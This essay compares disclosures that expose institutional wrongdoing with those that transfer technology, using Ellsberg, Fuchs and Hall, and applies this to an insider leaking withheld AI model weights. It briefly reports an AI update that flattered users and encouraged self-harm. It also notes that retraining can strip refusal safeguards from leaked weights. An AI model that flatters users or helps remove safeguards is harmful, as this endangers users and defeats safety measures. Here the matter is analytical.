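# Exposing Institutional Wrongdoing Versus Handing Over the Protected Technology

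## Revealing conduct and transferring a capability

People inside governments and companies sometimes disclose secrets without permission because they think the secrecy is illegitimate. Their disclosures can reveal an institution's conduct or transfer a capability. Daniel Ellsberg, an American military analyst, showed the public what its government had done by giving newspapers the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of US decision-making on Vietnam. Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, physicists who worked on the first atomic bomb, helped the Soviet Union make its own by giving it information about how to build one.

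Ellsberg made a conduct disclosure, which reveals to outsiders what an institution did, decided, knew or concealed. Fuchs and Hall made capability disclosures, which let the recipient build, run or copy a protected technology. The two can usually be told apart by whether the recipient is newly able to hold someone to account or to operate the technology. A mixed disclosure enables both, because the evidence of conduct also contains usable technical information.

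The same choice can arise at an AI company. Suppose a company has trained a powerful model that it uses internally but has not released (a withheld model), and an employee thinks the public has a right to know. The employee could tell people that the model exists or leak the model itself. The grievance is the same in both cases, but only the leak lets others run the model. The question is which a principled insider would choose. A principled insider is a person with authorised access who discloses out of conviction, not for money, for revenge or under pressure.

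The distinction between revealing conduct and transferring a capability is older than AI. Under the *Global Principles on National Security and the Right to Information* (2013), also known as the Tshwane Principles, a state should not keep secret that it has nuclear weapons, but it may keep secret how it makes them.

The philosopher Candice Delmas (2015), in *The Ethics of Government Whistleblowing*, makes a slightly different distinction. Building on work by the legal scholar Youngjae Lee, she argues that spies and traitors try to undermine the core resources a state needs to protect itself, such as its army and intelligence agencies, while whistleblowers challenge how the state uses its power, including its power to decide what is secret. Her distinction depends partly on the discloser's intent, which is harder for an outsider to check than what the recipient gains. The two approaches mostly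 agree, but they differ when someone who sincerely wants to expose wrongdoing hands over a working tool in the process.

A leak can be harmful without revealing an institution's conduct or transferring a capability. Delmas mentions the officials in George W. Bush's administration who tried to discredit Valerie Plame's husband by telling reporters that she was a CIA operative. They put her life in danger, but they transferred no technology and gave the public no means of holding the CIA to account.

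### Four differences

Writers on government classification have long distinguished secrets about decisions from secrets about technology. In *Subjective and Objective Secrets*, Quist defines a subjective secret as one that exists because an institution decided something, such as the date of an invasion, and an objective secret as a scientific or technical matter that others could work out for themselves. The physicist Louis Ridenour explained the difference to a US Senate committee in February 1946. Nobody could discover a number he had thought of and kept to himself, he said, but other people could work out how much uranium-235 a bomb needs without his help. Conduct disclosures mostly concern subjective secrets, while capability disclosures concern objective ones.

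This affects who can use the material. A decision can be described in a few words that almost anyone can understand, so a memo showing that officials lied is useful to any voter, judge or legislator. Technical secrets usually fill long reports that only specialists can follow. Quist adds that the user also needs industrial skill and the right materials. General Leslie Groves, who directed the American bomb project, told Congress in October 1945 that the biggest secret was the skill of American workers and managers, which no document could convey. Most people therefore have no use for a weapon design, and someone who publishes one for the benefit of humanity in practice gives it to the few who already have the factories, for whom it is extremely valuable.

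The distinction also affects whether anyone can undo the damage. An institution whose plan has leaked can change the plan, and most plans lose their value as secrets once the institution carries them out. But a technical procedure works as well in ten years as it does today, and nobody can make the recipient forget it. Disclosures of conduct can also do permanent harm, as when a leak gets a covert agent killed, but the information tends to become less useful to an enemy over time.

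A fair objection is that the discloser saves the recipient only time if the recipient could have worked out the technology alone. Groves himself told Congress that other nations could catch up if they spent the money and labour. The objection is right as far as it goes, and it means that the harm of disclosing a capability depends on how far behind the recipient was and on what the recipient does with the months or years gained.

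Holding an institution accountable often takes only part of the material. One page of minutes may prove that a board knew about a danger, and a journalist can black out the rest. The Tshwane Principles build on this. They would protect a person who goes public only if that person disclosed no more than was reasonably necessary to bring the wrongdoing to light. Someone who wants to share a technology probably could not meet that condition, because the recipient needs enough of the material to make the technology work, and removing any of it for safety makes the disclosure less useful for that purpose.

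Finally, an institution can respond to a conduct disclosure by changing its behavior. After Edward Snowden leaked documents about surveillance by the US National Security Agency, members of Congress introduced nineteen bills within six months to reform the agency's bulk data collection and the oversight of it, as Benkler (2014) recounts in *A Public Accountability Defense for National Security Leakers and Whistleblowers*. Introducing a bill does not change the law, but these bills show that legislators used what they had learned. After a capability disclosure, the recipients would still have the technology even if the institution admitted everything and reformed itself completely.

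### Proof and intermediaries

In practice, it is hard to reveal conduct without also transferring a capability, mainly because outsiders need proof. An institution can deny a bare allegation, and outsiders have little reason to believe an anonymous employee over an official spokesman. Chelsea Manning, a US Army intelligence analyst, leaked military records that included a count of the dead in Iraq and Afghanistan. The White House had denied having such a count, Delmas notes, and would have denied it again if a soldier had merely said that one existed.

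Documents can settle arguments over whether an accusation is true, but at an institution that guards a technology, engineers often write those documents for other engineers. A test report that proves a company knew its model was dangerous may also describe the dangerous behaviour in enough detail for readers to reproduce it. An insider who wants to be believed is therefore under pressure to release more technical material than the accusation needs.

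It is useful to identify the smallest amount of secret material that would make a claim about conduct credible. A dated internal announcement or a record of the decision not to release a model would probably be enough to show that a company has a model it is withholding. A copy of the model would be stronger evidence than either, but it would reveal far more than the claim requires.

How much an insider needs to disclose depends on who has to be convinced. Under the Tshwane Principles, independent bodies that oversee a state's security services should have access to all the records, technologies and systems they need for their work, and the power to compel testimony. An insider who reaches such a body may need no documents, because telling the investigators where to look is enough. A newspaper cannot compel testimony or access to records, so its reporters need documents. An AI company's regulator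 could be in either position, depending on its legal powers.

A journalist, lawyer, regulator or legislator can serve as an intermediary, who receives secret material and decides what to pass on. The intermediary can read a whole document to check that it is genuine and then publish only the part about conduct. Delmas thinks Snowden's disclosure was close to exemplary in this respect because he worked with journalists who edited the material carefully. She suggests that the website WikiLeaks took too little care when it posted Manning's documents unedited, though she adds that the release does not appear to have endangered military personnel.

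Using an intermediary does not remove every risk. Someone has to know the technology well enough to see which lines are dangerous, and a political reporter may not. The intermediary also has to keep the unpublished material safe. With mixed material, it makes sense to apply the test twice, once to disclosure to the public and once to disclosure to the intermediary. A reporter who holds a complete technical file has received the capability, or at least the means of passing it on, whatever the newspaper prints.

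### Motive and channel

A leaker's motive is separate from the kind of disclosure they make, though people tend to call a leaker a whistleblower if they approve of the motive and a spy if they do not. Either may act from sincere conviction or from spite. Delmas quotes the philosopher Stephen Nathanson, who wrote of Snowden that whether he is a patriot and whether he acted rightly "are two different questions". The Tshwane Principles treat the motive for a protected disclosure as irrelevant unless the person knew the information was false. Money doesn't change the kind of disclosure either. The banker Bradley Birkenfeld received a $104 million award from the US government for reporting financial wrongdoing at his bank, and he was revealing conduct whether or not he wanted the reward.

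Motive still helps predict what someone will do. A person who sells secrets will sell whichever kind brings more money, so asking what they would choose on principle reveals little. A principled insider's reasons for choosing one kind over the other are worth examining.

The channel does not determine whether a disclosure reveals conduct or transfers a capability. Publishing a weapon design in a newspaper still transfers a capability, and an employee who secretly tells a foreign government about a company's lies is still revealing conduct. The channel does affect who receives the information. A design given to one foreign state reaches only that state, at least at first, while a design on a public website reaches every state and anyone else with the skill to use it.

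### Model weights

In the AI case, the protected technology is mostly a set of numbers called weights. Developers train a model by running it on enormous amounts of data and repeatedly adjusting these numbers until its outputs are useful. To answer a question, a computer converts the text into numbers, combines them with the weights through a long series of calculations, and converts the result back into text. Whoever holds the weights has most of what the developer paid for, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment with contributions from over 100 experts, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars.

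Running a model's weights takes software that specifies how the numbers fit together and chips with enough memory to hold them all, which is a serious requirement for the largest models. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters (another word for weights). When it was announced in July 2026, it was set to become the largest known open-weight model (one whose developer publishes the weights for anyone to download), according to *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works* (2026). Its files take up about 1.56 terabytes, and on Nvidia's hardware it needs at least eight top-end data-centre chips.

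The research group Epoch AI found in August 2025 that a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run compact models as good as the best models of six to twelve months earlier. A leaked frontier model would still need enough memory for its full size. For this reason, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, expect misuse of the largest open-weight models to come mainly from well-resourced actors.

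The need for computers to run model weights is similar to the need for factories that Quist describes, but it is a smaller barrier. Someone who receives a bomb design still has to produce the uranium or plutonium and build the bomb. Weights are closer to the weapon than to the blueprint because they are already the finished product, and the recipient needs only somewhere to run them, such as computers rented from a cloud company.

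Nobody can recall released model weights, either. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a model that it ran on its own servers. When outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to the previous one. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month. A website can take a file down, which stops casual users, but people who already have copies can keep and share them. Tse and colleagues call open-weight release one-directional because a developer can release a closed model's weights later but can never take them back.

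A copy may also lose its safeguards. Some of these are filters that a company runs around the model to block dangerous requests and answers. They are separate from the weights, so the holder of a copy can leave them out. Others come from training the model to refuse. *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (2026) explains that a small amount of further training can remove the refusals, because refusal training leaves the dangerous knowledge in place. The researchers tried to remove the knowledge itself, testing their methods on harmless stand-ins for it, such as factual recall. They wanted a method that a developer could apply to a finished model, that would survive tampering, and that would leave useful skills intact, but none they tested met all three requirements.

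According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, removing harmful material from the training data can be ten times as effective against malicious retraining as defences added afterwards. Casper and colleagues still think that enough retraining can undo any model's safeguards, so the realistic aim is to increase the amount of retraining needed. A company that never meant to publish a model may have taken none of these precautions, and the report warns that stolen closed weights could circulate without any of the usual mitigations.

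One consideration on the other side is that the head start may be short. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Leaking a closed model that is already on sale might therefore advance what the public can download by only a few months, although a withheld model could be further ahead than anything on sale.

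Weights are themselves evidence. Tse and colleagues count independent scrutiny among the benefits of open release, since outsiders can compare what a developer claims about a model with how it behaves. A leaker could make the same argument, and in that sense a leak of weights both reveals conduct and transfers a capability. But an outside evaluator such as METR, an independent organisation that tests companies' models, can do much of this checking through access that the company provides, without the weights being published. The company has to agree to this, however, and a company that is hiding a model has little reason to invite evaluators in until someone reveals that the model exists.

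## Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall pass on the atomic bomb design

Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall worked at Los Alamos, the secret laboratory in New Mexico that designed the first atomic bombs. It was part of the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme of the Second World War. Neither knew about the other, but each gave the Soviet Union information about the plutonium bomb that the United States later dropped on Nagasaki. Both acted from political conviction, so they count as principled insiders.

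### What the two men passed on

Fuchs was a communist who had fled Nazi Germany for Britain. He volunteered his services to the Russians in 1942, according to the summary of his security-service file at The National Archives, and stayed in contact with them until 1949. He worked on the bomb in the United States from 1943 to 1945 and then at Harwell, Britain's atomic research centre. The physicist Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, told the FBI that Fuchs knew as much restricted information as anyone there and hardly needed to ask questions to find out what was going on.

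In his signed confession of January 1950, in The National Archives' *Klaus Fuchs confesses*, Fuchs said that at first he meant only to tell the Soviet authorities that work on the bomb was going on. They wanted more details, and he agreed to supply them. He began mainly with the results of his own work, but at Los Alamos he also gave them the principle of the plutonium bomb's design, which he called "the worst I have done". At Harwell he grew uneasy and began to hold some things back. According to a 1994 report by the Federation of American Scientists, a group that atomic scientists founded after the war, he still told the Soviets what he knew about the hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon, when an agent asked him about it.

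Hall arrived at Los Alamos in January 1944, aged 18 and fresh from Harvard, and did experimental work on both the uranium and plutonium bombs. That October he went to New York on leave for his nineteenth birthday. With the help of a college friend, Saville Sax, he found a Soviet agent and handed over a report on the laboratory and its scientists. More material followed over the next months, including a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. The Independent's *Obituary* of Hall says that probably only Fuchs was more valuable to the Soviet programme, and that Hall's first secrets from Los Alamos seem to have reached Moscow before Fuchs's did. According to the Atomic Heritage Foundation, Hall continued to pass information from the University of Chicago after the war, now about the hydrogen bomb.

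Hall had also planned to disclose little at first. In a statement published in 1997, he wrote that he had contemplated one brief meeting with a Soviet agent, just to say that the project existed. Both men therefore began with something close to a conduct disclosure and ended up transferring a capability. They were dealing in secret with a government that wanted to build the weapon, so it asked for more, and they had no intermediary to decide what to leave out.

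A British court sentenced Fuchs to 14 years in prison on 1 March 1950. The case against him rested entirely on his confession. He served nine years and then moved to East Germany. The FBI questioned Hall in March 1951, but he admitted nothing, and nobody ever charged him. The main evidence against him was a Soviet telegram from November 1944 that American codebreakers had deciphered. The usual explanation for the lack of charges is that the FBI did not want to reveal that it could read such messages.

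The Nation's *One Brother Gave the Soviets the A-Bomb. The Other Got a Medal* finds this unconvincing, because Moscow already knew about the codebreaking. It argues that the Air Force protected Hall to keep his brother Edward, one of its best missile engineers, and notes that the Air Force promoted Edward soon after the FBI interviewed him. The argument is an inference from timing, since the Air Force says it has no file on the matter. Hall moved to Cambridge in 1962, became a respected biophysicist and died in 1999, a few years after the US government declassified the telegrams.

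### Why they did it

Fuchs spied in large part because he trusted the Soviet Union. He said in his confession that when he began spying he had "complete confidence in Russian policy" and believed that the Western Allies were deliberately letting Russia and Germany fight each other to the death. After the war he came to disapprove of many Soviet actions, but he still expected the Soviets to build a new world, and he imagined that one day he would live in it and tell them what they were doing wrong. He did not spy for money. The Federation of American Scientists reports that his courier once offered him $1,500 and he turned it down.

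Hall's reasons had more to do with distrust of the United States. By the summer of 1944 Germany was losing the war, and he began to worry about what would happen if America alone had the bomb afterwards. He thought another depression might bring a fascist government to power in Washington, and that such a government could use the bomb to dominate the world. The Soviet Union was doing most of the fighting against Hitler, but its allies were keeping it out of the project. Hall believed a second nuclear power would deter the first, and he told CNN in 1998 that "the right thing to do was to act to break the American monopoly."

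Almost everything known about Hall's motives comes from Hall himself, about fifty years later, so The Independent advises caution. But other people at Los Alamos had similar thoughts. The physicist Martin Deutsch recalled that most of them believed the Russians should at least be told that the bomb existed. David Greenglass, a technician there who also spied for the Soviet Union, testified that he had thought "they would offset each other" if both great powers had the bomb.

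### How much time the Soviet Union saved

The Soviet Union's first atomic bomb, tested on 29 August 1949, was largely a copy of the American plutonium design. Most estimates are that spying saved the Soviets about two years. The Federation of American Scientists gives that figure for all the spies together, and thinks the Soviet Union would otherwise have had a bomb in the early 1950s. An official Russian television programme in 1993 said Fuchs alone saved at least two years. The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson (2023) also estimates about two years. Joseph Albright and Marcia Kunstel, the journalists who told Hall's story in *Bombshell*, estimate two to five years, according to The Nation.

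The estimates differ because nobody knows how fast the Soviet programme would have gone without spies. American forecasts are one possible baseline. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* recounts that a group of physicists predicted in 1946 that the Soviets would need five years, which would make them two years early. Groves, the Manhattan Project's director, thought after Hiroshima that they would need at least ten, which would make them six years early. But these forecasts were partly guesses about Soviet industry, which Groves's chief of security later said Groves had underestimated. The test may therefore have come early as much because the forecasts were wrong as because of the spying.

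Igor Kurchatov, the physicist who directed the Soviet project, originally promised a bomb by 1947, the historian David Holloway explains in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway’s Interview*. Even with the stolen information, the 1949 test came two years later than he had promised.

Kurchatov's main obstacles were material. In August 1945 the Soviet Union did not know where it would find enough uranium. A search party had found a hundred tons of uranium oxide in a German town that spring, and according to one of the searchers, Kurchatov said this saved a year on his first experimental reactor. Large deposits in the Soviet zone of Germany were discovered only in 1946. Later the engineers had to shut down their first plutonium-producing reactor for a year. By 1951 more than 600,000 people worked in the programme, about half of them mining or prospecting for uranium. Documents from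 Los Alamos could not replace that work, so someone who thinks the uranium supply set the programme's pace will give the spies less credit.

The Soviet Union also had good physicists. Two of them, Yulii Khariton and Yakov Zeldovich, were calculating the conditions for a nuclear explosion until the German invasion interrupted them in 1941. Holloway thinks such physicists could have built a bomb without espionage, though more slowly. But Fuchs told them about a serious problem with plutonium that they could not have found at the time, because they had no plutonium to test. Khariton told Holloway that he and Kurchatov copied the American design because they were under pressure to build a bomb quickly. The Soviets also had an original design, which later turned out to work, so the stolen one mainly gave them speed and confidence.

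Soviet officials did not always make good use of the intelligence they received. A British report explaining that a bomb was feasible reached Moscow in October 1941, but nobody acted on it. The country was fighting for survival, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected a trap. Kurchatov could not tell most of his colleagues where his information came from. Instead, he suggested promising lines of research at meetings, and the physicists did the research themselves (Carnegie Corporation, 1995, summarizing Holloway's book).

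The hydrogen bomb allows a rough comparison between research done with and without stolen information. In 1948 Fuchs passed on American ideas for the bomb, which proved unworkable. Soviet leaders then set up two groups to study the problem and showed the intelligence to only one of them. The other group, which included Andrei Sakharov, came up with the design that the Soviet Union tested first, in August 1953. This is a single case involving a different weapon, but it is a reason not to assume that stolen information always saves time.

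Hall's share of the time saved is even harder to estimate. If he had done nothing, Fuchs would still have supplied the plutonium design. But Hall's material filled gaps in Fuchs's, according to Albright and Kunstel, and a second independent source must have mattered a good deal to someone as suspicious as Beria. The Soviets had other sources as well. The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019) reported that two historians had identified another spy at Los Alamos, Oscar Seborer, and nobody has yet established exactly what he gave away. Hall's contribution could have been anything from a few months to a large part of the total.

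### Testing the monopoly argument

Hall's fear of an American monopoly had some basis. Groves told the physicist Joseph Rotblat at Los Alamos that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. In late 1949 David Lilienthal, who headed the US Atomic Energy Commission, wrote in his diary that some military men thought war was inevitable and that a leading congressman wanted to strike first. The philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested in 1948 that threatening immediate war might force Russia to disarm.

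But the United States had its monopoly for four years and did not attack. Robert Serber, another Los Alamos physicist, said that people with these fears "did not understand America". The monopoly also did not intimidate Stalin, who blockaded West Berlin from June 1948 to May 1949, before he had a bomb. According to Holloway, he did not expect an American attack in those years.

The Nation defends Hall by citing American plans for a pre-emptive strike with the hundreds of bombs the United States would have had by 1951. It says the early Soviet test thwarted these plans, and it gives the Hall brothers some of the credit for the fact that nobody has used a nuclear weapon since Nagasaki. But the Soviet Union was going to get the bomb anyway, so Hall can take credit only for what the Soviet bomb prevented during the time he helped to save, roughly 1949 to 1951, or to 1954 on the highest estimate.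 That period includes 1951, so the claim has some basis. However, military staffs draw up many plans that presidents never approve, and the Federation of American Scientists concluded that the earlier Soviet bomb made little difference to whether America started a preventive war.

The Korean War also began in that period, in June 1950. Stalin had agreed to the North Korean invasion only after many appeals, and the Federation thinks he might conceivably have delayed his agreement without a bomb. Even though the Soviets had the bomb, Truman hinted at using nuclear weapons when a reporter asked him about Korea, and Eisenhower later threatened to use them. There is little sign in Korea that having two nuclear powers restrained anyone in those years.

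Hall's argument was weakest in its assumptions about the Soviet Union, which was already a dictatorship when he gave it the bomb design. He wanted a counterweight to the United States in case it became one. The Soviet programme used prisoners to mine its uranium, and very few of them went free afterwards, according to Holloway's book, as quoted in The New York Review of Books. In a statement reprinted by The Independent, Hall called his younger self "immature, inexperienced and far too sure of myself" and said he had been mistaken about the nature of the Soviet state. He still thought that "in essence" he had been right.

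At 19, Hall could have known about Stalin's record, because American newspapers had covered the show trials in the 1930s and the pact with Hitler in 1939, although by 1944 wartime friendship had made that record easier to overlook. He did not know that Fuchs was already spying or that Stalin had ordered a bomb project in 1942. He acted nine months before anyone had tested an atomic bomb and before the United States had a policy on what to do with it after the war. He was predicting how two governments would behave over decades, and he could not take the design back if he was wrong. KSMU's *Steve James on his new film about a Manhattan Project scientist* (2023) includes an interview clip in which someone asks Hall whether he had thought that he was breaking the law and might be executed, and he answers no.

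According to The Nation, Hall expected a nuclear standoff to lead to the ban he wanted, as had happened with chemical and germ weapons. Instead there was an arms race, and by the mid-1980s the world had about 70,000 nuclear weapons. The spying may also have helped advance the American hydrogen bomb. Fuchs confessed four days before Truman announced that the United States would go ahead with it. The Federation says his confession did not determine the advice Truman received, but may have made the decision politically inevitable.

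Much of the American establishment later accepted the idea of a nuclear balance. Groves wrote in 1961 that the danger of one-sided atomic war would pass only when each great power had a full arsenal, and by the 1960s US defence secretaries were arguing for strategic balance. The Federation, which strongly disapproves of the spies, grants that this may partly vindicate them. Gusterson once asked a Russian weapons designer how he had felt when he realised he had given Stalin the bomb. The man replied that he could finally sleep after four years. Gusterson agrees that the world ended up with the mutual deterrence Hall wanted rather than the international control of nuclear weapons that Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, had hoped for. He does not think this outcome is worth celebrating.

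### Colleagues who shared the worry

Several scientists had similar fears but gave the Soviets nothing. The most eminent was the Danish physicist Niels Bohr, who wanted Roosevelt and Churchill to tell Stalin about the project before the bomb was ready, as a first step towards international control. He failed to persuade either leader, and in September 1944 they agreed to enquire into his activities and ensure that he leaked nothing to the Russians.

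Rotblat resigned from the Manhattan Project at the end of 1944. The Federation of American Scientists says he left because Germany was not going to get a bomb, while The Nation says he left over the exclusion of the Soviet Union. Officials did not allow him to tell his colleagues why, so the project lost one physicist and his departure started no discussion. He later campaigned against nuclear weapons for half a century and shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize, but none of that affected the bomb in 1945.

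In June 1945 a committee of scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, led by the physicist James Franck, sent the government the Franck Report. The committee argued that secrecy could not preserve the American lead for long and that other nations might catch up in three or four years. It warned that a surprise attack on Japan would set off an arms race, and proposed first demonstrating the bomb in an uninhabited place. Within days a panel of senior scientists that included Oppenheimer advised that no demonstration was likely to end the war. The report did not change how the United States used the bomb, but its forecast was accurate, since the Soviet test came four years later.

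Leo Szilard, who had been on Franck's committee, tried again in July with a petition to President Truman, which about seventy scientists signed. It asked Truman not to use the bomb on Japan unless he had made the surrender terms public and Japan had refused them. Officials classified the petition as secret and then argued that it had to be locked up because they could not spare troops to guard it, and Truman never saw it.

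This record is the best argument for what Hall did. Bohr had access to heads of government and failed to persuade them. The others resigned, reported and petitioned, and officials kept each protest from reaching the public before Hiroshima. Someone who had watched this could reasonably conclude that no permitted form of dissent would affect policy.

But Hall had not seen these routes fail. He contacted the Soviets in October 1944, before Rotblat left and more than seven months before the Franck Report. The rebuff to Bohr was only weeks old, and it was secret. Hall had not tried any of these routes himself, and at 19 he would probably have had even less success than Szilard, but their failure was not why he turned to espionage. Most of the failures were failures to stop the bombing of Japan, which Hall's disclosure did not stop either. After the war the scientists could speak openly, and they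 spent decades pressing for arms control. The first real agreement, a partial ban on nuclear tests, came in 1963.

### Whether a conduct disclosure could have helped

Fuchs and Hall at first intended only to tell the Soviet Union that the bomb project existed. That would have achieved very little, because Moscow had known about the project since 1941. Holloway told the Atomic Heritage Foundation that he was sympathetic to Bohr's plan when he began his research but came to doubt it, because Stalin would have wanted his own bomb regardless of what he was told. He still thinks a frank statement from Truman in July 1945 might have left less bitterness between the two countries. But only a president could have made that statement, and it would not have ended the American monopoly.

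Telling the American public during the war would also have told Germany and Japan. The government itself announced the bomb in August 1945 and soon published an official account of the project. Alan Nunn May, a British physicist who had given the Soviets a sample of enriched uranium, decided to stop meeting their agents because of the official release of information and the prospect of international control. He had wanted other countries to know about atomic energy and take it seriously, and publicity could achieve that. It could not achieve Hall's aim, which was for another country to have the bomb.

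There was some hidden conduct to expose. Many scientists had joined the project out of fear of a German bomb, and by the summer of 1944 American officials had concluded that there would not be one. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the military had no interest in telling the scientists. Albert Einstein, whose letter to Roosevelt had helped start the American effort, later said he would never have lifted a finger if he had known that the Germans would fail. Reports of Groves's remark about the Soviets also circulated at Los Alamos, and Gusterson says they were what worried Hall, but the public knew nothing about the remark. An insider who told colleagues about the German failure might have persuaded others to leave, as Rotblat did, and one who took both matters to Congress might at least have forced a debate about what the bomb was for. Probably too few scientists would have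 left to slow the work, since most stayed on after Germany surrendered in May 1945.

A revelation of that kind would have dealt with only part of Hall's complaint. It could have embarrassed officials who meant to threaten the Soviet Union, but Hall also feared what some future American government might do, and nobody can leak evidence of that. He objected to the American monopoly on the bomb, which the United States did not hide after Hiroshima. Anyone who objects to a single company's holding a powerful AI model would face the same difficulty. The American monopoly could end only if the United States gave up the bomb or shared control of it, as Oppenheimer hoped to persuade it to do, or if another country built one.

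## Daniel Ellsberg and the Pentagon Papers

Daniel Ellsberg copied two sets of secret papers at about the same time. The first was the Pentagon Papers, which showed how successive American presidents had misled the public about Vietnam. Newspapers began publishing them in June 1971. The second set concerned plans for nuclear war. Ellsberg meant to release it later, but a storm scattered it before he could. The Pentagon Papers are a clear case of exposing institutional wrongdoing, but the nuclear papers are harder to classify.

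### What the study showed

In June 1967 Robert McNamara, the US Secretary of Defense, ordered a history of American decisions on Vietnam. By then he no longer believed in the war he had helped to start. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Pentagon Papers* (2007), 36 analysts compiled the study, mainly from Defense Department files. They finished in January 1969 with 47 volumes covering 1945 to 1968. About 3,000 of the 7,000 pages were narrative and the rest were government documents. The men in charge marked the study "Top Secret—Sensitive". They added "Sensitive", which was not an official classification, to signal that disclosure could cause embarrassment.

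Kobrick (2019), in *The Pentagon Papers in the Federal Courts*, summarises the first newspaper articles. They reported that the United States had carried out secret raids on North Vietnam for months before Congress authorised escalation in the Tonkin Gulf Resolution of August 1964. Officials had drafted that resolution before the supposed North Vietnamese attacks that were meant to justify it. President Lyndon Johnson campaigned that autumn as the candidate of restraint, although his administration had decided by September that it would have to bomb the North. In April 1965 he decided to send American ground troops on the offensive and hid the change from the public.

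The documents also showed what officials told each other about the purpose of the war. In public, Johnson and McNamara said they wanted an independent, non-communist South Vietnam. In a March 1965 plan, McNamara's aide John McNaughton gave 70 percent of the weight to avoiding a humiliating American defeat and 10 percent to giving the South Vietnamese a better, freer life.

Many people had suspected much of this. A Washington Post editorial said that the story was "not new in its essence", but that nobody had seen it so thoroughly documented. Ellsberg argues in *Secrecy and National Security Whistleblowing* that this is why insiders usually need to release documents and not just testify.

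Nothing in the study explained how to build or operate a weapon. Justice William Douglas reviewed the items that most worried the government and wrote in the U.S. Supreme Court case *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971) that they were "all history, not future events". A federal judge drew the same contrast in 1979 when deciding whether a magazine could explain how a hydrogen bomb works.

Solicitor General Erwin Griswold, arguing for the government, made eleven claims of harm in a sealed brief. The National Security Archive's *Brief for the United States (Secret Portion)* later checked them one by one. One concerned a 1961 military plan for blocking part of Laos. The plan used far too few troops to work in 1971, and the government later printed it in its own edition of the Papers. Another concerned American interception of enemy radio messages. North Vietnam already knew about this,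 and the study's analysts had no clearance for the details.

The Archive campaigns against excessive secrecy, but Air & Space Forces Magazine, which is much less sympathetic to leakers, also concludes that the Papers did no significant harm to national security. It adds that they could have done such harm, because the war was still going on and they gave North Vietnam insight into how American leaders thought. Griswold said in 1989 that he had seen no "trace of a threat to the national security" in what the newspapers published. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, worried that other governments would stop trusting the United States with their secrets. That is harder to check, because governments seldom announce that they have decided to share less.

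### From the Senate to the newspapers

Ellsberg had worked on the study and had authorised access to a copy at RAND, a research organisation that advised the Pentagon. He began photocopying it on 1 October 1969 with the help of a former colleague, Anthony Russo. The first newspaper article appeared more than twenty months later, and he spent most of that time trying to interest Congress in it.

Ellsberg describes his attempts to give the papers to Congress in *Daniel Ellsberg's Efforts to Release the Pentagon Papers to Congress*, a chapter of his memoir. Senator William Fulbright, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, was enthusiastic at first, and by December 1970 he had almost all of Ellsberg's material. But his aide Norvil Jones feared that the administration would stop sending the Senate classified documents if Fulbright published the material. Fulbright asked, "Isn't it after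 all only history?" and wanted an example of a revelation that would attract wide attention.

Ellsberg replied that no single page mattered very much. The documents mattered because they showed a pattern of private pessimism, escalation and public deception, which a reader might need a thousand pages to see. This is a problem for the idea that an insider should disclose as little as possible, because proving that several administrations lied habitually takes a long record, even if one memo can prove a single lie.

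In January 1971 Senator George McGovern promised to read the Pentagon Papers aloud on the Senate floor, where the Constitution protects members from questioning about what they say. He was running for president, and a week later he telephoned to say he could not. Senator Gaylord Nelson seemed so unwilling to try anything unusual that Ellsberg never offered him the Papers. Senator Charles Mathias accepted other documents but, as Ellsberg recalls, did not want to deal with the Papers.

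Theodore Hall had tried no permitted form of dissent before he went to the Soviets. Ellsberg's approach to Congress was also unauthorised, but he chose people with the power to hold hearings and cut off money for the war. They did not help him, mostly for political reasons, and Fulbright's aide suggested that Ellsberg might give the study to the New York Times instead.

According to the NZ Herald, Ellsberg began discussing the study with Neil Sheehan, a Times reporter he had met in Vietnam, on the night of 2 March 1971. Sheehan copied it without Ellsberg's knowledge. The Intercept (2023) describes a long-buried memo in which Sheehan recounts admitting to his editors that he had lied to his source. Ellsberg wanted the study published, so the deception did not defeat his purpose, but it shows how little control a source has once a reporter has seen the material.

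The Times spent about three months on the documents before its first article on 13 June. It printed 134 of them with its own summaries, about 5 percent of the whole by the study director's estimate. When a court stopped the Times, Ellsberg went into hiding and supplied copies to the Washington Post and more than a dozen other papers. Late on 24 June a Post editor handed a set to Senator Mike Gravel outside a Washington hotel, as Hond (2021) recounts. Gravel entered it in the Congressional Record, as Ellsberg had asked McGovern to do.

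### The volumes he held back

Ellsberg kept from the newspapers four volumes that covered efforts between 1964 and 1968 to open peace talks, often through go-betweens from countries such as Canada, Poland and Norway. Similar contacts were still under way in 1971. According to the National Security Archive, he feared that the Nixon administration would use the release of these volumes as an excuse to halt the talks. Air & Space Forces Magazine gives another reason, which could also be true, that he wanted to avoid being criticized for harming the talks.

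The government told the courts that it did not know exactly what had leaked, and the courts agreed to assume that the whole study was compromised. As a result, the first claim in Griswold's secret brief was about the negotiation volumes, which no newspaper had because Ellsberg had decided to withhold them. That claim was one of the government's better arguments for stopping publication.

Ellsberg may have been too cautious. The government released more than 99 percent of the text of these volumes in 1978, and the Archive found nothing in it that insulted the allies Griswold had worried about. But the war was over by then, so the release is weak evidence of what publication would have done to negotiations in 1971. Ellsberg sensibly distinguished evidence of past decisions from information that could disrupt something still going on.

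### What could justify stopping publication

The Justice Department sued the Times on 14 June 1971. No federal administration had ever asked a court to stop a newspaper from publishing. On 30 June the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the government had not met the "heavy burden" of justifying such an order. All nine justices wrote separate opinions, and no majority agreed on a test for future cases.

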